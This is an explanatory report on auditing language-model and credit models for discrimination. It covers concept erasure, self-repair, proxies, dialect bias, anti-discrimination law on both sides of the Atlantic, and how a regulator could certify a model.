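The left side is the information that the edited representation keeps about the original. The right side is the uncertainty about the original that remains once the group is known. The result assumes a finite number of possible representations, none of which occurs in both groups. For two equally large groups, it means that perfect erasure removes at least one bit of information. The bound may be impossible to reach for a particular dataset, in which case more is lost. The lost information may also be exactly what the decision needs.

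Even when erasure makes a representation independent of group, the representation can still reveal something about group among equally qualified people. He et al. prove that it must do so if qualifications and group are associated and the representation is still informative about qualifications.

Practical methods have struggled to get close to perfect erasure. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) compared existing erasers on three text datasets, one of biographies labelled by gender and two of social media posts labelled by race on the basis of dialect. After erasure by the best earlier method, nonlinear classifiers were still 8 to 14 percentage points more accurate at predicting the attribute than always guessing the larger group would be.

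The paper's own method, Obliviator, works in rounds. In each round, an encoder learns to reduce a measure of both linear and nonlinear dependence. A second step then makes the information needed for the task easier to find, so that the next round is less likely to destroy it. After enough rounds, the classifiers did about as well as always guessing the larger group. When the method also used the task labels, it removed race from the social media posts with little loss of accuracy on the task. Removing race removed more of the information about mood when the data was unbalanced, as in one test where 80% of the happy posts were in African American English and 80% of the sad ones were in standard English.

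Obliviator is less useful for auditing a finished model than for building a fairer one. It produces a new set of numbers that the original model's later layers can't process, so someone has to train a new classifier on them. The result then describes the new classifier rather than the original model. Deleting a column and retraining has the same weakness. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) is better suited to audits because it learns a projection of the original activations that aims to prevent nonlinear predictors from recovering the concept. The paper describes nonlinear erasure as largely an open problem.

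For now, the safest procedure is to train a small neural network to recover the attribute from the edited model. If the network succeeds, unchanged decisions don't show whether the original model used the attribute. The auditor can also swap names or other clues in the input and run the edited model on both versions. If the swap changes decisions, the edited model is still picking up the attribute.

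### Other components can take over

Erasing an attribute from one part of a network may have little effect because another part supplies the same information. The lender that refuses anyone from postcode 1 or school 1 has the same redundancy in its inputs. In a language model, later layers can use the activations of earlier words, so the applicant's name may still be available after an edit at the last word.

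When part of a model is disabled, later parts can partly compensate, which researchers call self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when one attention layer, which moves information between words, was disabled, a later one often increased its contribution. In the middle layers of the network, this and other adjustments restored about 70% of the model's lost preference for its original answer.

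Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, study GPT-2 Small on the task that Makelov and colleagues used. If Mary and John go to a shop and John gives a drink to someone, the model has to supply the name Mary. Three attention heads, which are parts of attention layers, do much of this computation. The model's score for "Mary" is 2.57 above its score for "John", and deleting all three heads reduces this lead by only 0.28 because eight other heads compensate. Deleting all eleven heads does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

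Gong and colleagues prove that a completely inactive backup component can look identical to an irrelevant one while the main components are working. Their method therefore compares two states of the model.

1. Choose the components already known to matter.
2. Delete each of the other components in turn, and measure how much the output changes.
3. Remove the known components and repeat step 2.
4. Rank the other components by how much their effect has grown.

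This ranking identified the eight known backups with an AUC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that examined only the intact model. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the AUC fell to about 0.40, so the method was detecting backups for those particular heads and not just damage to the network. An auditor could start with the components that seem to carry gender. The published score counts any change in the output, so measuring the change in the gap between men and women would be better for this purpose.

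An edit can have a small effect even when no backup has taken over, because a later component may already have been cancelling part of what the edited one did. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) describes this kind of partial cancellation. Suppose one component lowers a woman's score by 1 point and a later one responds by adding back 0.7. Deleting the first also removes the response, so her score rises by only 0.3 points. That figure understates what the first component does by itself, but it correctly answers the auditor's question because it is the net amount by which the component's signal lowers her score.

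Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this kind of counterweight explains self-repair. They asked four language models whether statements were true, and located one or two neurons in each that carried more than half of the effect. They then varied the signal in those neurons from its normal value (λ = 1) through no signal (λ = 0) to the opposite signal (λ = −1). The contribution of a later component *r* followed a straight line:

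contribution = own*ᵣ* + γ*ᵣ*λ.

A negative slope γ*ᵣ means that the component opposes the signal even without intervention. Of the 81 testable components, 68 had a reliable slope, which was negative in 52. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the results at other doses well, with an *R*² between 0.65 and 0.91 across the four models.

On the name task in GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten heads that Ahmad and colleagues could test followed the same law, and all seven were counterweights. Some apparent backups may therefore have been active all along. A dormant backup would contribute nothing until the main signal had weakened enough to switch it on, so an auditor can look for the difference by weakening the signal by several different amounts.

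Neither of the 2026 studies tested a protected attribute, so it isn't known how often self-repair hides discrimination. Swapping names after the edit is again a simple check. The swap will still change decisions if a backup has taken over, but it should change nothing if the edit has removed a signal along with its counterweight. Editing every layer, as Karvonen and Marks did, reduces the risk, although Ahsan and Wallace found no benefit from extending their edit from one layer to five.

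### Features that reveal a group only together

A feature can be harmless for most people but reveal a protected attribute for a few. This happens with complex proxies, where several features reveal the attribute only in combination. Tests of one feature at a time can miss these proxies. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* offers a way to find such combinations by analysing the reasons for a single decision.

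The method uses abductive explanations, which are minimal sets of facts about an applicant that guarantee the decision, whatever the applicant's other features. To find one, a program starts with everything known about the applicant and tries dropping the facts one at a time. It restores a fact only if some applicant who matches the remaining facts could get a different decision. The order in which it drops facts can affect which explanation it finds.

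The next step adds background knowledge *K*, a set of rules that all real people satisfy. A feature is a proxy in a given context if *K* and the context don't determine the protected attribute on their own, but do once the feature's value is added. The context must not mention the feature or the attribute, and at least one person must fit the description.

The paper's example uses a simplified version of the German credit data, with ten yes-or-no features and a single-layer neural network. In this dataset, no woman is both single and borrowing for a car. Wanting a car loan doesn't reveal an applicant's sex by itself, but it does when combined with being single. An applicant, Yahya, gets a good credit rating, which is explained by his age, low savings, short previous loan, car purchase and single status. The explanation doesn't include sex, so changing his recorded sex would leave the decision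 the same. But every real person who fits the explanation is a man, so the paper classifies the decision as biased by proxy.

Another reason changing his recorded sex would be a poor test is that it would produce a single woman borrowing for a car, a combination the background rule excludes. The paper proves that whenever a proxy of this kind exists, two models can make identical decisions about all real people while only one of them fails the test of changing the protected attribute, because they differ in how they treat people who don't exist.

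Yahya's decision still counts as fair under the paper's separate fairness test, because the model gives the same good rating to women who are not single but are in the same age group and have similar savings and loans. Finding a proxy in an explanation therefore doesn't establish that the model disadvantages anyone.

The main weakness is that the background rules allow no exceptions. Single women buy cars, and the paper's appendix works through an application from one, Hawa, whom the paper's rule excludes. The census data's "husband" category contains one woman, which would be enough to stop the category from counting as a proxy for sex. An auditor could relax the definition and flag any explanation for which, say, 95% of matching applicants belong to one group. The example also presents only one explanation for Yahya, although the paper's definition of bias requires every explanation of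 the decision to be biased. Finding every explanation would be far harder for a large language model than for a network with ten yes-or-no inputs.

Averages can also hide the effect of a combination. If a combination applies to 2% of applicants and lowers their scores by 20 points, its average effect is only 0.4 points, so it would rank below a hobby that moves everyone's score by 1 point. For larger models, the practical remedy is to look at the applicants with the largest individual effects, see what they have in common, and test that combination on new applicants. Testing it on the same applicants would exaggerate the effect, because the auditor chose them for their large effects.

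### A signal that the contrast set leaves out

An auditor who looks for race by comparing names or explicit labels may miss other signals of race, the best known of which is dialect. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) summarizes a 2024 study by Hofmann and colleagues in which models expressed comparatively positive stereotypes about African Americans when a prompt mentioned race, but made negative judgements when only features of African American English suggested it. The contrast was especially strong in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which were trained with human feedback.

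An internal intervention could miss a proxy such as dialect. Suppose stating that an applicant is Black shifts two activations by (2, 0), writing in African American English shifts them by (0.5, 1.5), and the score is minus twice the second activation. An explicit statement of race then has no effect on the score, but dialect lowers it by 3 points. If the auditor learns the race direction from explicit statements and removes it, only the first activation changes, so the 3-point penalty remains.

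Later research suggests that dialect prejudice can also affect model training. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) examined reward models, which score a language model's answers during training and so influence what it learns to write. *Dialect vs Demographics* reports that reward models were about 4% less accurate on texts in African American Language, often scored them lower than other texts, and steered conversations towards White mainstream English. Filtering may add to the problem. African American Language makes up only 0.007% to 0.18% of documents in major training datasets, partly because filters remove it disproportionately.

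An audit that scores one applicant at a time could also underestimate dialect bias. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) finds stronger bias when models compare texts directly, as a recruiter might ask them to do with two applications. But the study measured which stereotypes the models associated with each dialect, so it is unclear how far these associations would affect final decisions.

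Evidence from models' internals is mixed on whether explicit labels are enough to find indirect signals. In *Tracing the Latent Threads*, three language models had to infer patients' race from clinical sentences that mentioned only a language or a country. Llama 3.1 8B classified 395 of 537 White patients as Asian. The study then reversed the activations of two sets of neurons, one found from explicit statements of race and the other from indirect clues. Reversing the first set removed the most common wrong answer in all three models, while reversing the second did not fully remove it. The study suggests other parts of the network may have compensated, but it didn't measure this.

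That result is limited evidence for explicit labels because the task was to name a race. Neurons that help produce the word "Asian" will affect that answer whether or not they explain why the model inferred that race. A hiring decision doesn't require the model to name anyone's race, so the same neurons could be much less useful there. Karvonen and Marks provide better evidence that a direction can extend beyond its contrast set, since intervening on their race direction also reduced the gap between applicants with links to different colleges.

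Other research suggests that the right features to remove depend on how a prompt presents people. When *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025) removed features linked to racial bias in a task about names, bias fell by 34% and the model's text became only slightly less fluent. Removing features linked to gender bias in a task about professions lowered bias by 6% and reduced fluency far more. The study concludes that researchers need to identify features separately for each prompt format.

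The best safeguard is to use several kinds of clue and keep one out of the contrast set. An auditor could learn the direction from names, colleges and explicit statements, then test the edit on pairs of texts that differ in dialect. If the edit closes the gap for names but not for dialect, it has missed something. People who speak the dialect should check the rewritten texts, because a careless rewrite could also change the meaning or make the writer sound less educated. This test can still miss signals that nobody thought to include, so the auditor should also compare outcomes between the groups in real applications.

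All of these failures can happen by accident, but a developer who knew the test in advance could also train a model to pass it.

| Condition | Symptom | Best available remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The model uses a proxy but doesn't represent the attribute | Name swaps change nothing, but outcomes differ between groups | Rank the proxy as a concept, compare groups within each of its values, and vary a second clue |
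| Equal averages hide a difference | Average scores match, but approval rates differ, overall or among equally qualified people | Compare approval rates as well as averages, and estimate the direction within each level of qualification |
| The encoding is nonlinear | A linear probe fails after erasure, but a small neural network succeeds | Test nonlinear probes on new data, and repeat the name swap on the edited model |
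| Another component takes over | Removing two components together has more effect than the sum of their separate effects | Edit several layers, use several doses, and search for components whose effect grows after the edit |
| Features reveal the group only together | The average effect is small, but a few people have large effects | Test combinations on new applicants, and use abductive explanations for small models |
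| The signal is outside the contrast set | The edit works for names but not for dialect or another clue | Learn the direction from several kinds of clue and test it on one left out |

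## Would the result count as evidence of unlawful discrimination, and who can run the test?

A measured effect of gender on a model's decisions does not by itself prove that anyone broke the law. Someone who sues over a hiring model has to choose a legal theory, and each theory requires different evidence.

| Legal theory | What the claimant has to show | Most relevant evidence | Room for justification |
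|---|---|---|---|
| Disparate treatment (US) | Intentional discrimination, or explicit use of the protected attribute | The model's inputs, and what its developers intended | Very little |
| Disparate impact (US) | A neutral practice that harms one group more than another | The gap in outcomes between groups | A legitimate need for the practice |
| Direct discrimination (EU and Britain) | Less favourable treatment on the ground of the attribute, with or without intent | The change in the claimant's own result when the attribute or a very close proxy changes | Very little |
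| Indirect discrimination (EU and Britain) | A neutral practice that puts one group at a particular disadvantage | The gap in outcomes between groups | A proportionate means to a legitimate end |

Interventions on concepts fit direct discrimination best, because that theory concerns the reason for a decision. A disparate-impact case starts with a gap in outcomes, which an intervention can help explain. An employer will more easily defend a gap that arises through applicants' qualifications than one that arises through their names. A claimant might also present an edited model as a less harmful alternative, but would need evidence that it still picks good candidates.

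Disparate treatment is the hardest claim to support with such a result. As Weerts and colleagues explain, most scholars have assumed that an American firm avoids disparate treatment by leaving protected attributes out of the inputs, unless someone chose the other inputs in order to disadvantage a group. A model that infers applicants' race without anyone having planned it may therefore not qualify. If the firm reads an audit showing this and keeps using the model, a claimant could argue that the choice was deliberate. But that argument could easily fail, because a firm can know about an effect without intending it.

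### Why the proxy predicts the outcome

Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz treat proxy discrimination as a special case of disparate impact, in which a proxy predicts the outcome because the protected attribute is causally linked to that outcome. Weerts and colleagues illustrate this with an insurer that looks at membership of a support group for Huntington's disease. Membership predicts medical costs because members tend to carry the mutation that causes the disease. Similarly, part-time work might predict fewer car insurance claims because women more often work part-time and tend to drive more safely.

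Suppose instead that a hiring model rewards a wide vocabulary, and that education both widens people's vocabulary and makes them less likely to be religious. The model will disadvantage religious applicants, but vocabulary predicts qualifications because of education, not religion. Prince and Schwarcz would count this as ordinary disparate impact.

An auditor can't draw this distinction by intervening on the model. Suppose two lenders have identical models that refuse everyone in postcode 1. The first trained its model on the decisions of staff who refused everyone in group A. The second trained its model on repayment records, and people in postcode 1 had defaulted because a local factory closed. Only the first lender's model meets Prince and Schwarcz's definition, but every intervention will give the same result for both. The auditor has to find out where the training data came from and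 why the proxy predicted the outcome.

### When using a proxy is direct discrimination

Weerts, Binns and their co-authors argue that some uses of proxies are direct discrimination under EU law. The claimant has to show that the proxy is inextricably linked to the protected attribute and that it significantly influenced a worse result, even if it wasn't the main cause. A protected attribute that ranks tenth among the concepts in a hiring model could therefore still make a decision unlawful.

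Once a claimant has shown both, the firm generally can't defend itself by explaining why it used the proxy. Predictive accuracy is no excuse either. The EU's Court of Justice ruled against using gender to set insurance premiums, even though gender helps predict claims.

The link is usually the harder part to prove. British courts require an exact correspondence, so everyone the criterion disadvantages must have the protected characteristic. In *James v Eastleigh*, a swimming pool let people in free once they reached the state retirement age, then 60 for women and 65 for men. The policy disadvantaged only men, so it was direct discrimination, even though it made no difference to men under 60 or over 65.

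The EU court has been somewhat more flexible. It found that a workplace ban on large, conspicuous signs of belief could be direct discrimination because some religions require a head covering, even though the ban would also affect someone wearing a large political badge. But it refused to treat country of birth as inextricably linked to ethnic origin. Weerts and colleagues infer from these cases that a correlation is not enough, and that claimants must be able to say the criterion would not have applied to them but for the protected attribute. Weerts and colleagues acknowledge that the courts have never stated this explicitly.

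The lender's postcode rule would fail the British test because it also refuses 100 people from group B, so the lender would face a claim of indirect discrimination, which it could try to justify. Most of the proxies audits have found in language models, such as colleges, hobbies and dialect, would probably fail too, because people outside the group share them. The "husband" category in the census data is a much stronger case.

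A model's internal estimate of gender is harder to classify, because nobody wrote it down as a criterion and it is sometimes wrong. It is closer to a second kind of direct discrimination, in which the attribute consciously or subconsciously influences a person's decision. Internal interventions may be most useful as evidence for this second kind. However, Weerts and colleagues set it aside because judges have decided such cases by intuition, without a clear test that could apply to a machine.

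To prove that a model used a simple proxy, a claimant can change the proxy in their own application and see whether the result changes. They only need to be able to query the model. Proxies made of many clues are harder to test. An auditor can easily test whether a model marks down résumés containing the word "women's", but would struggle to change the gender suggested by someone's writing style without changing anything else. Weerts and colleagues warn against treating a pass on their tests as a certificate that a model doesn't discriminate.

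### An internal effect with equal outcomes

In the mortgage study, steering reversed many of Gemma's approvals, although swapping names had almost no effect on its decisions. The steering result alone would be weak evidence of unlawful discrimination, because no real applicant was assessed by a steered model. Disparate impact requires a worse outcome for a group, and direct discrimination requires worse treatment of a person.

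Equal approval rates don't prove that a model treated everyone lawfully. If GPT-4o-mini marks down software developers for having men's names, a man can complain of direct discrimination even if men's qualifications bring their average score back up. Applicants can also complain if a model rejects ten people of one race and ten of another because of their race. Weerts and colleagues count a lower score as a likely form of less favourable treatment, so the auditor should compare individual scores as well as group averages.

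### The federal retreat from disparate impact

In April 2025, an executive order made it US policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". A year later, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) applied this policy to lending. Its final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (CFPB, 2026), states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not authorise disparate-impact claims. The rule took effect on 21 July 2026, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026).

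Under the CFPB's new commentary, using a neutral criterion that works as a proxy is unlawful only if someone designed or applied it intending to advantage or disadvantage people based on a protected characteristic. A manager who drew the postcode boundary to keep group A out would still break the law, but a lender whose model learned the same boundary from old records would not.

The earlier commentary also warned that neutral factors in credit scoring systems could be challenged for their effects. The new version drops this warning and states that scoring systems generally "treat all applicants objectively". For a model that takes names or free text as input, an auditor could test that assumption by swapping names.

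The rule reflects only the CFPB's reading of the lending statute. The Supreme Court has accepted disparate-impact claims under the main federal laws on employment and housing, but has never decided whether the lending statute allows them. The CFPB acknowledges that congressional reports from the 1970s support such claims, but relies on the wording of the act. On 29 October 2026, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers asked a federal court to stop the changes (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). This was the second lawsuit against the rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

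The attorneys general of Massachusetts and 13 other states take the opposite position in *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*, published in September 2026. They write that disparate-impact liability remains the law and that neither the president nor federal agencies can rewrite statutes. The guidance creates no new rights, but it indicates what these states are willing to enforce. One of them reached the Earnest settlement over college default rates.

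New Jersey adopted its own disparate-impact rule, and the Mortgage Bankers Association sued to block it. The association argues that the rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). If courts accept this argument, lenders could also become wary of fixing a model with an internal edit, since finding the direction to edit usually requires labels for race.

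### New rules on automated decisions

Colorado's 2024 AI law would have required firms to take steps to prevent algorithmic discrimination. In May 2026, before the law took effect, the state replaced it with an act that focuses mainly on notice (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). According to the Colorado General Assembly's summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), from 1 January 2027 developers must document a system's intended uses, categories of training data and known limitations. A firm that turns someone down must explain the system's role within 30 days, and the person can ask for a human review.

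None of these duties requires a firm to test for bias, and an explanation of the system's role won't give a rejected applicant enough information to run an intervention. But the act sets out how courts should divide fault between developers and the firms that use their systems when someone sues under existing discrimination law. That gives both a reason to find out what a model relies on.

California offers more direct incentives to test. Its civil-rights rules on automated hiring, in force since October 2025, make evidence of anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant to both a discrimination claim and the defence. Separate privacy rules take effect on 1 January 2027 and cover systems that make important decisions without meaningful human involvement. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that businesses must generally let people opt out or appeal to a human. One exception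 covers systems that only assess a candidate's ability to do a job, but they must work for that purpose and not unlawfully discriminate, so an employer relying on it would be wise to have test results.

In Britain, the Equality and Human Rights Commission has looked into LinkedIn's tools for targeting job advertisements. *Data Ethics Professionals #16* (Open Data Institute) describes the concern that an advertiser can select people by current employer, education or group membership, and so unintentionally steer women towards care work and men towards better-paid technical jobs. The regulator treats this mainly as a risk of indirect discrimination, so the relevant evidence is who sees the advertisements.

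### Hiring tools that pass when the data are pooled

Bias audits required by law usually compare outcomes. New York City, for example, requires employers to have automated hiring tools audited every year for differences in selection rates by sex, race and ethnicity. A common benchmark is the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's four-fifths rule, which flags a group if its selection rate is less than 80% of the highest group's rate. If a tool recommends 50% of White applicants and 38% of Black applicants, the ratio is 76%, which is below the threshold.

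Whether an audit finds adverse impact can depend on which applications the auditor combines. *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (Stanford HAI, 2026) describes a Stanford study of 4 million applications by 3.4 million people to 1,700 job postings at 150 employers, all assessed by one vendor's tool. The researchers found no adverse impact when they pooled the tool's recommendations. When they examined each position separately, they found that 26% of Black applicants and 15% of Asian applicants had applied to positions where their group fell below the four-fifths threshold. If the tool had recommended Black and Asian applicants at the same rate as the most favoured group, 40,000 more of their applications would have advanced.

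Suppose a tool recommends 60% of Black applicants and 40% of White applicants for warehouse jobs, and the reverse for finance jobs. If all four combinations of race and job have the same number of applicants, the tool recommends 50% of each racial group overall, but it fails the four-fifths test for each job.

The study doesn't establish why the rates differed. Stanford HAI says the tool discriminated in the flagged positions, but the four-fifths rule is only a screening threshold, and applicants' qualifications may also have differed. An auditor could help separate these explanations by running an intervention for each position.

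### How a regulator could certify a model

Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *On Testing for Discrimination Using Causal Models*, consider a bank that wants to have its lending model certified by a regulator but keep the model secret. They propose a "grey box" arrangement, in which the bank discloses every input and how it calculates each one, and lets the regulator query the model. The bank can also ask the regulator to allow variables correlated with gender, such as salary, but it must show a business need for them.

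By their definition, the model is fair if changing the sensitive variables while keeping the allowed variables fixed never changes a decision. This has to hold for every applicant, so opposite effects on different people can't cancel out.

A model that never receives gender as an input could pass this test and still rely on proxies. The regulator therefore also checks whether the disallowed inputs reveal sensitive variables. For a sensitive variable *X* and a set of disallowed inputs *Y*, the requirement is

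|P(*X* = *x*) − P(*X* = *x* | *Y* = *y*)| / sd(*X*) < ε,

where sd is the standard deviation and the regulator chooses ε. In the lending example, learning that someone lives in postcode 1 raises the probability that they belong to group A from 0.5 to 0.8. The standard deviation is 0.5, so the result is 0.6, and the postcode fails unless the regulator sets a very lenient threshold.

A second check applies the same formula within groups of people who have the same values of the allowed variables. For example, pet ownership might be equally common among men and women but correlated with a high salary only among men. Pet ownership alone then wouldn't help predict gender, but it would in combination with salary.

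The regulator also needs to know how the bank calculates its inputs. In one example, a bank gets permission to use salary, then converts all salaries to its own currency unit and changes the last digit to 0 for men and 1 for women. A salary of 87,325 becomes 87,320 or 87,321, and the model can then base its decisions entirely on gender.

Allowing a variable can also make a fair model count as unfair. Suppose women have low salaries and low impulsivity, men have high values of both, and the bank approves anyone with a high salary or low impulsivity, so everyone gets a loan. If salary becomes an allowed variable, the regulator holds a woman's salary at "low" while changing her gender. Her impulsivity changes to high, so she no longer qualifies for the loan and the bank fails the test. The choice of what to hold fixed can decide whether the bank gets its certificate, so it is an obvious thing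 to dispute in a lawsuit.

Checking every possible applicant is co-NP-complete, so no known method is fast in all cases. With 1,000 yes-or-no inputs, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible applicants. Chockler and Halpern argue that this matters little in practice because the regulator only has to check people who actually apply, and has few sensitive variables to change for each one. They worry more that the bank may have better software than the regulator and so find proxies that the regulator misses.

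Their proxy check measures whether an input could serve as a proxy, not whether the model uses it as one. It would be of little help with a language model that reads an applicant's letter, since almost any letter reveals something about its writer. Intervening on the model's internals could test whether it uses the proxy. Chockler and Halpern treat a neural network as a causal model whose internal variables someone could change, but a regulator who can only submit queries can't change them.

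### Weights, labels and simple models

Anyone can download an open model and intervene on its weights, the numbers set during training. With a closed model, only the vendor can do this unless it grants access or a court orders it to. Even the vendor may be unable to run the most informative test, because it lacks the employer's prompts and job applications. Mistral's racial gap was small until the prompt included details about the company, so a vendor that tested only a prompt without those details would have missed most of the gap. Ideally, the vendor and the employer would test the model together, and an outsider would fix the contrast set, layers and doses in advance, since each of these choices can change the result.

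Labels are another obstacle. Regulation B bars American lenders from asking most applicants about their race, with exceptions that include testing their own compliance. Article 10 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets developers of high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Without such data, auditors often estimate race from surname and address:

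P(group | surname, postcode) ∝ P(group | surname) × P(postcode | group).

In the lending example, suppose 20% of people with a certain surname belong to group A. For someone with this surname in postcode 1, the two products, 0.2 × 0.8 and 0.8 × 0.2, are equal, so the estimated probability of group A is 50%. If the surname were equally common in both groups, the estimate would depend only on the postcode and would be 80%.

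This can make an audit circular. If the labels come largely from postcodes, a "race direction" learned from them will largely be a postcode direction, and the auditor will find an effect of race in any model that uses postcodes. Comparing groups within the same postcode would normally expose the problem, but not when people who share a postcode nearly all get the same label. Auditors can avoid this by swapping names or by learning the direction from invented scenarios, as Karvonen and Marks did. They still need real labels to measure the gap in outcomes that a disparate-impact claim depends on.

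Many credit models are scorecards or sets of decision trees, which lack the internal representations that these methods require. An auditor can still randomise the inputs or, if the lender discloses the model's rules, look for the step that uses the proxy.
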